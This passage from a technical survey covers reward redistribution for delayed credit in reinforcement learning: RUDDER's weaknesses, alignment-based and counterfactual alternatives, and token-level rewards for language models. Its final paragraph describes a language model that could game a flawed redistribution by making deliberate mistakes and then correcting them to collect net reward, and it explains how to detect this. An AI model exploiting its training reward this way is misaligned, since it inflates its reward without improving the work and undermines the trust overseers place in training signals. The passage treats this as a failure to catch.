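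Suppose taking the key raises the predicted return by 0.5, and the LSTM's forget gate is 0.99 while the agent walks to the door. If the prediction is proportional to the cell's content, that increase shrinks to 0.30 after 50 steps, so the agent loses a little reward at every step even though it is doing what it should. If the output gate stays shut until the agent reaches the door, the prediction doesn't rise until then, and the agent gets no reward for taking the key.

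Training the LSTM to predict at every step discourages both patterns, because they make the intermediate predictions too low. RUDDER also removes both gates, and *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* still describes the method this way in 2026. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also proposed a cell without these gates for use with IG, because a gate that acts on stored content can make the output depend on early inputs in a highly nonlinear way.

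Contributions that cancel cause a different problem. LRP can give two inputs scores of 300 and −299 when the total is 1. A reader can recognise such scores as unstable, but an agent trained on them would receive a huge reward followed by a huge penalty.

The early preprint could make this worse, because it corrected the scores by multiplication. If $h_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $g$ is the predicted return, the reward for the step was

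$$r_t = \frac{G}{g}\,h_t$$

Suppose the scores are 3 and −2.9, so the predicted return is 0.1, but the true return is 0.5. The formula multiplies both scores by 5, which gives rewards of 15 and −14.5. The final version instead keeps the rewards at 3 and −2.9 and adds the missing 0.4 as an extra reward.

LRP can also give too little credit to contributions that cancel. In Hao's counting network, letters whose effects had cancelled in a memory cell received almost no relevance. If an agent won a point and then lost it through a mistake, it might get no reward for the first action and no penalty for the second. Accurate prediction differences would give it +1 and then −1.

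Cells that only add positive amounts avoid cancellation, but the Atari LSTM doesn't use them. Its cell inputs pass through tanh and can be negative. Cancellation matters less when the rewards are prediction differences, because a reward can't be larger than the change in the prediction, however large the contributions that cancel inside the network are.

### Habits that accompany success

An LSTM learns to use anything that helps it predict the return, including behaviour that doesn't affect the return. Suppose an agent's old policy jumps on the spot at the start of 10% of episodes and has an average return of 0.2. Its new policy jumps in 90% of episodes and has an average return of 0.8, for reasons unrelated to jumping. If the LSTM trains on equal numbers of episodes from each policy, jumping is good evidence that the new policy is playing.

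Before the first action, the LSTM's best prediction is 0.5. It rises to 0.74 if the agent jumps and falls to 0.26 if it doesn't. The reward is therefore +0.24 for jumping and −0.24 for not jumping, although jumping is useless.

This wouldn't happen if all the episodes came from one policy and the LSTM had the same information as the agent. The policy would then choose at random whether to jump in a given situation, much as experimenters assign treatments at random. A difference in average return between jumping and not jumping would be a real effect of the action under that policy.

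RUDDER doesn't fully meet these conditions. For Atari, it keeps up to 128 sequences for training the LSTM and favours those with large prediction errors or unusual returns. An unusual sequence from an old policy can therefore stay in the collection while the agent changes. Keeping such sequences helps the LSTM learn about rare rewards but also makes the jumping problem possible.

The predictor can also go out of date, because the expected return after an action depends on what the agent does next. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that an ideal redistribution is defined for one policy. In the coin game, the agent that gets the coins half the time receives 1 for the bag, 1 for the first coin and 0 for the second, if the starting prediction counts towards the first reward. Suppose the agent then learns to collect both coins whenever it has the bag. An up-to-date predictor would give it 2 for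 the bag and nothing for the coins. The old predictor still gives 1 for the bag and 1 for the first coin, so the agent doesn't receive half of the bag's value until it collects that coin.

Retraining the LSTM solves this problem but changes the agent's rewards. When the reward for the bag rises from 1 to 2, the agent's estimates of future rewards become wrong, even though the game hasn't changed. The Atari version also rescales rewards by the largest return seen so far, so a new maximum changes the scale of every reward, and both the agent and the LSTM have to adjust.

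There is little direct evidence of how often agents are rewarded for actions that merely correlate with success. Arjona-Medina and colleagues support their method with recordings in which the rewards go to sensible events, such as surfacing for oxygen in Seaquest and moving towards the treasure in Venture. These examples are encouraging, but they don't show how many rewards go to useless habits.

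### What the theorem protects

RUDDER's theorem guarantees that none of these failures changes the optimal policies, as long as the rewards in every episode still add up to the true return. In the jumping example, the average return under the new policy is 0.8 whether or not the agent jumps. After a jump, the agent gets +0.24 immediately and can expect another 0.06 later. Without a jump, it gets −0.24 immediately and can expect 0.54 later. Both add up to 0.30, the difference between 0.8 and the starting prediction of 0.5. An agent that counts all its rewards therefore has no reason to jump, but one that counts only the immediate reward does.

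The theorem applies only if the rewards add up exactly to the return. As *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* describes the method, they add up to the LSTM's last prediction, which only approximates the return, so the theorem doesn't apply without a correction. Suppose one strategy earns 1 but the LSTM predicts 0.9, while another earns 0.95 but the LSTM predicts 1. The agent would learn to prefer the second strategy, even though it earns less.

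The proof also assumes that a reward is worth the same whenever it arrives. Many reinforcement learning methods instead multiply a reward by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 120 after 100 steps is worth 44 at the start, while a reward of 100 after one step is worth 99. If redistribution moves the smaller reward to the beginning but leaves the larger at the end, the agent will prefer the smaller. Arjona-Medina and colleagues avoid this by not discounting in their theory, which covers tasks that end.

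Even when its conditions hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee fast learning. Learning speed depends on how much reward the agent can still expect after each step, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues call $\kappa$ (kappa). The closer $\kappa$ is to zero, the better the redistribution. For the LSTM in which the bag opens the input gate, the table shows the rewards for picking up the bag when the agent has an even chance of getting both coins or neither.

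| Redistribution | Average reward for the bag | Expected later reward ($\kappa$) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all reward at the end) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LRP-all | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| IG with a zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accurate prediction differences | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sum is always the true value of picking up the bag. LRP-all moves the later reward from the end of the episode to the coins, but when the agent decides whether to take the bag, it is no more helpful than the original reward.

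This matters most for algorithms that treat the immediate redistributed reward as the action value. This shortcut is valid with an ideal redistribution, because the immediate reward then ranks the actions in a state correctly. With LRP-all, the shortcut would assign the same value to taking the bag and leaving it. With IG, it would count only half of the bag's value. If picking up the bag also carried a penalty of 0.7, the agent would leave it, because 0.5 is less than 0.7, even though taking it would be worth 0.3 on average. The task still has the same optimal policy, but the algorithm no longer optimizes for it.

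The early Atari agent relied on this shortcut, but it also used eligibility traces to count some of the later rewards. The final version learns separate estimates of the future redistributed reward and the future original reward, so it doesn't have to assume that the redistribution is ideal. Q-learning doesn't need that assumption either, because it adds the expected later rewards to the immediate one.

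Another option is to estimate $\kappa$ and use it to correct the rewards. If the agent can predict at step 10 that it will get a reward of 5 at step 30, the correction adds 5 at step 10 and subtracts 5 at step 30, so the total stays the same. But the agent has to learn $\kappa$ by temporal-difference learning, so information about the later reward again travels back step by step, though only across whatever delay the redistribution has left.

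None of these options guarantees that the agent finds an optimal policy. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that such guarantees are hard to prove in general, because learning can settle on a policy that is stable but not optimal. The agent also has to find a reward before RUDDER can redistribute it. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with rare rewards, the final score was 0 with and without RUDDER.

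## What has been tried instead to assign credit for delayed rewards?

When an agent can't find a reward by itself, people can supply successful episodes as demonstrations. But they usually record only a few, and RUDDER's LSTM needs many. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaces the LSTM with sequence alignment, a technique biologists use to compare proteins.

### Aligning a few demonstrations

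Align-RUDDER assumes that successful episodes share the events that matter. It works in five steps:

1. Turn each demonstration into a sequence of events. An event is a cluster of similar changes between consecutive states, such as gaining a certain item. There should be about 20 kinds of event, because with many more, a good alignment looks no better than a random one.
2. Set the scores for matching events. Matching an event with itself scores $1/p$, where $p$ is the event's share of all events in the demonstrations. An event with a share of 2% scores 50, and one with a share of 20% scores 5. Matching two different events usually scores a small negative number.
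3. Align the demonstrations by inserting gaps until the total score is as high as possible.
4. Build a profile, a table with the score of every event at every position in the alignment.
5. Align each new episode with the profile after every step, and pay the agent for any increase in the score.

With $S_t$ for the alignment score after step $t$, the reward is

$$r_t = C\,(S_t - S_{t-1})$$

The constant $C$ scales the rewards to the average return of the demonstrations. A correction at the end makes the rewards sum to the true return, so RUDDER's theorem still applies and a bad alignment doesn't change the optimal policies.

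Align-RUDDER's rewards are still differences between consecutive values, but the values come from an alignment model instead of a neural network. In a small game where the agent needs a key to open a chest, Patil and colleagues built alignment models and LSTMs from 2, 5 or 10 episodes. Alignment detected 96% of the key events on average, and the LSTM detected 46%. They counted an event as detected if its reward was above the episode's average, which is a fairly lenient criterion. On two grid-world tasks with up to ten demonstrations, Align-RUDDER also needed significantly fewer episodes than RUDDER to reach 80% of the demonstrators' average return.

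The hardest test was mining a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which first requires gathering materials and building a series of tools. Patil and colleagues aligned the ten fastest successful human demonstrations and split the task into 31 sub-tasks at the events with high rewards. A separate agent learned each sub-task, first by imitating the demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning.

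The system obtained a diamond in 0.1% of attempts, which requires an average success rate of about 80% on each of the 31 sub-tasks. According to Patil and colleagues, no earlier system had mined a diamond while learning the sub-goals itself. They didn't run RUDDER's LSTM on Minecraft, so the result doesn't show how much of the success came from alignment rather than from imitation or splitting up the task.

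Dinu and Hofmarcher (2022) use the same alignment to explain how an agent or a person plays. In Minecraft, the events with high rewards, read in order, form a strategy: collect a log, make planks, build a crafting table, and so on. The strategy leaves out collecting dirt, which happens by accident while digging, and torches, because most of the experts dug in near darkness without them. Dinu and Hofmarcher say a strategy is difficult to extract from RUDDER's LSTM because its predictions often change only slightly between events.

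As the torches show, such a strategy describes what successful players had in common, which may include habits that didn't help them. If all ten experts had jumped at the same point, jumping would have become part of the profile and received a high score because it was rare elsewhere. Alignment can therefore still reward habits that accompany success without contributing to it. If every demonstration follows a different strategy, alignment also fails and the reward stays at the end. Dinu and Hofmarcher suggest including at least two demonstrations of each strategy.

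*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) works in the opposite direction, using explanations to assign rewards. It moves a reward to the events cited in an explanation of it. If those events have their own explanations, the reward moves further back, up to a maximum depth. The total reward stays the same, but moving rewards can still change the best policy if the agent discounts the new rewards. The new rewards also depend on whether the explanations are true, which keeping the total the same doesn't guarantee.

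### Learning the step rewards directly

RUDDER trains a network to predict the return and then works out each step's share. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, skip the second stage. They train a network $\hat R(s,a)$ to output a reward for each state and action, and penalise it if the rewards don't sum to the return $G$:

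$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(G - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat R(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\right]$$

The network takes only the current state and action as input, so later events can't change a step's reward. There is also no need for a product rule or for subtracting consecutive predictions.

Computing this loss for an episode of 1,000 steps means running the network 1,000 times. Ren and colleagues instead pick $K$ steps at random, add up their rewards and multiply the sum by $T/K$. With $K = 64$, they need only 64 runs. They prove that this is the same as adding a penalty to the original loss. For one episode, the penalty is

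$$T^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)\,\frac1K\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\right)$$

where the variance is taken over the steps of the episode. The penalty favours rewards that vary little within an episode, and it vanishes if $K = T$. At the other extreme, $K = 1$, each state and action simply gets the average return of the episodes that contain it, divided by $T$. An older method called IRCR does almost exactly that.

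Some such preference is necessary because many different rewards have the same sum. In the coin game, suppose the state shows the current step and whether the agent has the bag. These two sets of rewards both add up to the return in every episode:

| Event | Rewards A | Rewards B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the bag | 0 | 1 |
| Takes a coin, with the bag | 1 | ½ |
| Misses a coin, with the bag | 0 | −½ |
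| Anything without the bag | 0 | 0 |

If the agent takes each coin half the time, B assigns the bag's full value immediately and leaves an expected later reward of zero. A assigns the bag no reward, as LRP-all did. Both have the same loss, and preferring smooth rewards is different from preferring early ones.

The method also depends on what the state contains. If the state doesn't show whether the agent has the bag, $\hat R$ can't distinguish the coins that count from those that don't, whereas an LSTM could store that information from earlier steps. Because the rewards only approximately sum to the return, the guarantee about optimal policies is also only approximate.

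Ren and colleagues compared their method, randomized return decomposition, with RUDDER on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The robots had to learn movements such as running, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps with a single reward at the end. Across 30 runs per task, randomized return decomposition generally learned faster and ended with better policies. The paper shows these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores. Removing the variance penalty made the results worse on most tasks.

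The randomized return decomposition paper gives two reasons for RUDDER's weaker results. Predicting a return over such a long time is hard, and RUDDER needs fresh episodes from the current policy, while randomized return decomposition can reuse old ones. The comparison therefore reflects more than how the two methods divide the return. The tasks also suit randomized return decomposition unusually well, because the researchers made each final reward by adding up the simulator's ordinary step rewards, so step rewards with the right sum were certain to exist.

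### Finding the causes of a hidden reward

Saliency methods sometimes find the right time step but the wrong feature. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, address this for rewards by learning which features of the state and action produce them. They assume that each step has a true reward that the agent can't see:

$$r_t = g(C^s \odot s_t,\; C^a \odot a_t,\; \text{noise}), \qquad G = \sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_t$$

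Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the masks $C^s$ and $C^a$ contain a 1 for every feature that affects the reward and a 0 for the rest. The method jointly learns the masks, the function $g$, and a model of how each feature affects the next state. A penalty on the number of connections pushes it to leave features out. The agent then sees only the features that influence the reward, either directly or through a later state.

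On eight MuJoCo tasks, the method beat randomized return decomposition and IRCR. Its return was about 15,000 on the simulated cheetah, compared with 12,500 for the best competitor, and about 6,500 on the four-legged "ant", compared with 6,000. Zhang and colleagues left RUDDER out of the comparison on the grounds that the two competitors had already outperformed it.

Part of the gain comes from hiding useless features from the agent, not from better rewards. When the agent saw the whole state, its returns were lower on every task. The strength of the penalty matters too, as these results for a simulated swimmer after a million steps show:

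| Penalty on state features | Share of features kept | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 159 |
| 0.000003 | 50% | 220 |
| 0.000005 | 66% | 262 |
| 0.00005 | 17% | 158 |

The standard deviations range from 25 to 102, so only the broad pattern that keeping too many or too few features hurts is reliable.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the hidden rewards and their causes can be recovered if, among other things, no unobserved factor influences both the features and the reward. This seems to conflict with the coin game, where rewards A and B give identical returns in every episode. The returns alone can't distinguish between such alternatives, though the penalty on connections may help.

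Finding the true step rewards also doesn't remove a delay that is part of the task. If the game rewards only coins, the correct hidden reward for the bag is zero, and the agent still has to learn the bag's value from the coins.

### Would the reward have come anyway?

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, look at each reward separately and estimate whether the action made it more likely. Their method, counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), calculates a coefficient for action $a$ in state $s$ and a later reward $u$:

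$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{p(a \mid s, u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

The denominator is the probability that the policy chooses the action. The numerator is the probability that it chose the action, given that the reward came later. A network estimates the numerator from finished episodes.

Suppose an agent takes a key 20% of the time, then picks apples for small random rewards, and finally reaches a locked door with treasure behind it. It can only get the treasure if it took the key, so COCOA's coefficient for the treasure is $1/0.2 - 1 = 4$ for taking the key and $-1$ for leaving it. The agent is equally likely to get apples with or without the key, so their coefficient is $0.2/0.2 - 1 = 0$. COCOA multiplies each reward by its coefficient when it updates the policy, so the apple rewards don't affect how it updates the choice to take the key, however random they are.

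An older method, hindsight credit assignment, uses the later state in place of the reward. This assigns credit incorrectly if the state shows whether the agent has the key. When the agent reaches an apple with the key, the state implies that it took the key earlier, so taking the key gets a coefficient of 4 for every apple as well. RUDDER's explaining-away problem has a similar cause. COCOA can have the same problem if nearly every state has its own reward value, because the reward then identifies the state.

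When the key and door were 100 steps apart, COCOA needed fewer episodes to learn to fetch the treasure than any method Meulemans and colleagues compared it with. Hindsight credit assignment did little better than REINFORCE, a basic method that credits every action with all the rewards that follow it. RUDDER wasn't part of the comparison.

Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, found a weakness in COCOA. COCOA applies the coefficients only to later rewards and credits the immediate reward in full to the action just taken, even if that reward is pure noise. In their test task, only the first of 50 actions matters. It determines whether the last reward is 0.02 or −0.02, while all other rewards are randomly −0.08 or 0.12. COCOA learned slowly here even with perfect coefficients. Extending the coefficients to immediate rewards made learning much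 faster. In a separate test with one choice between two actions, this change cut the variance of the updates from 5.99 to 0.11. The researchers still recommend standard methods when useful feedback soon follows an action.

COCOA compares an action with what usually happens under the policy. A stricter comparison is with what would have happened in the same episode if the action had been different but the luck the same. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) pursues this by using information from later in the episode to estimate how much of the return was due to outside events. Subtracting that amount leaves a less noisy measure of the action's effect.

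In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) replay an episode with some actions replaced by ones the policy might have taken. If a step's state and action match the original, they keep its recorded outcome; otherwise they draw a new one. An action's credit is its Shapley value, averaged over different sets of replaced actions. They use this credit as the action's reward and prove that these rewards preserve the optimal policy.

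A game in which the first action leads to one of two branches illustrates the problem. On the "skill" branch, the last action decides whether the agent gets 1 or 0. On the "luck" branch, a coin toss decides the reward, so the last action deserves no credit. RUDDER is likely to have trouble here because its correction at the end can credit or blame the last action for the toss.

Li and colleagues compared their method with nine others, including RUDDER and COCOA, on three small tasks. On the two hardest, theirs learned from fewer episodes, while the others took much longer or never settled on a solution. However, it has to generate outcomes for actions the agent didn't take, which is easy in a small game but much harder in a task without a good simulator.

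### Rewards for single words and tools

Training a language model involves the same kind of delay. The model writes a response one token at a time, but a reward model, a network that estimates how much people will like the response, usually scores only the finished text. Chan and colleagues (2024) divide that score among the tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights. If the score is 2 and three tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, their rewards are 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6.

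The shares add up to the score, and RUDDER's theorem applies to any such division, whether or not the network is recurrent. But attention weights are never negative, so in a response with a positive score, a factual mistake with a large attention weight gets a large positive reward. Shapley-type scores, which researchers tried for this purpose in 2025, can at least be negative.

Most of these networks are transformers, in which attention connects each token directly to earlier ones. Credit therefore doesn't fade as it passes back through a long chain of states, and no forget gate can erase it. These problems return in hybrid models with recurrent layers. Methods for transformers must still choose how to split credit between attention weights and values, which is similar to choosing a product rule for recurrent networks.

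Using scores as rewards can fail in the same ways with any architecture. A token's score can change with what the model writes afterwards. Phrases that only accompany good answers can receive credit, and scores go out of date as the policy changes. A closing sentence that repeats the result can take credit from the calculation that produced it, much as a state that shows the key can.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization* uses a form of occlusion. It masks a stretch of the model's reasoning, measures how much the probability of the answer falls, and gives the tokens in that stretch more weight in training if the fall is large. A calculation such as "23 + 45 = 68" therefore gets more weight than "Let me think". On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this consistently improved on equal weights for three models from the Qwen and Llama families, and training reached the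 same accuracy sooner. Reversing the weights made results worse, which suggests that they carry real information. Like other forms of occlusion, the method can miss a calculation that the model writes twice, because masking either copy alone may leave the answer's probability unchanged.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the same idea to whole agents. A "thinker" and a "solver" work on a problem together, and the thinker's reward is the joint result minus the result the solver gets alone. If the solver succeeds either way, the thinker earns nothing. The solver's separate attempt doesn't depend on what the thinker wrote this time, so subtracting its result doesn't change which thinker policy is best. But if the task needs both agents, credits calculated this way for both would sum to twice the reward, as occlusion scores did in the coin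 game.

*TRACER* (2026) deals with agents that call several tools and must decide how much of each tool's output to keep in context. A learned model predicts the later cost of the agent's choices, then predicts it again as if the agent had kept one tool's output in full. The difference is how much shortening that output adds to the predicted later cost. If shortening it saves tokens worth 0.3 but adds 0.5 to that cost, the credit for the choice is −0.2. Because the model's predictions can be wrong, TRACER also splits a penalty equally among all active tools, which doesn't require a model.

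A policy could exploit any of these schemes if the redistributed rewards stop adding up to the true score. Suppose a language model makes a mistake that lowers its expected score by 1, then corrects it and regains 1. With accurate prediction differences, the two rewards cancel. But if the training program discards negative rewards, the model gets a net reward of 1 each time, so it can increase its total by making mistakes on purpose and correcting them. Plotting the total redistributed reward alongside the original score would reveal the problem, because the total would climb during training while the score stayed flat.
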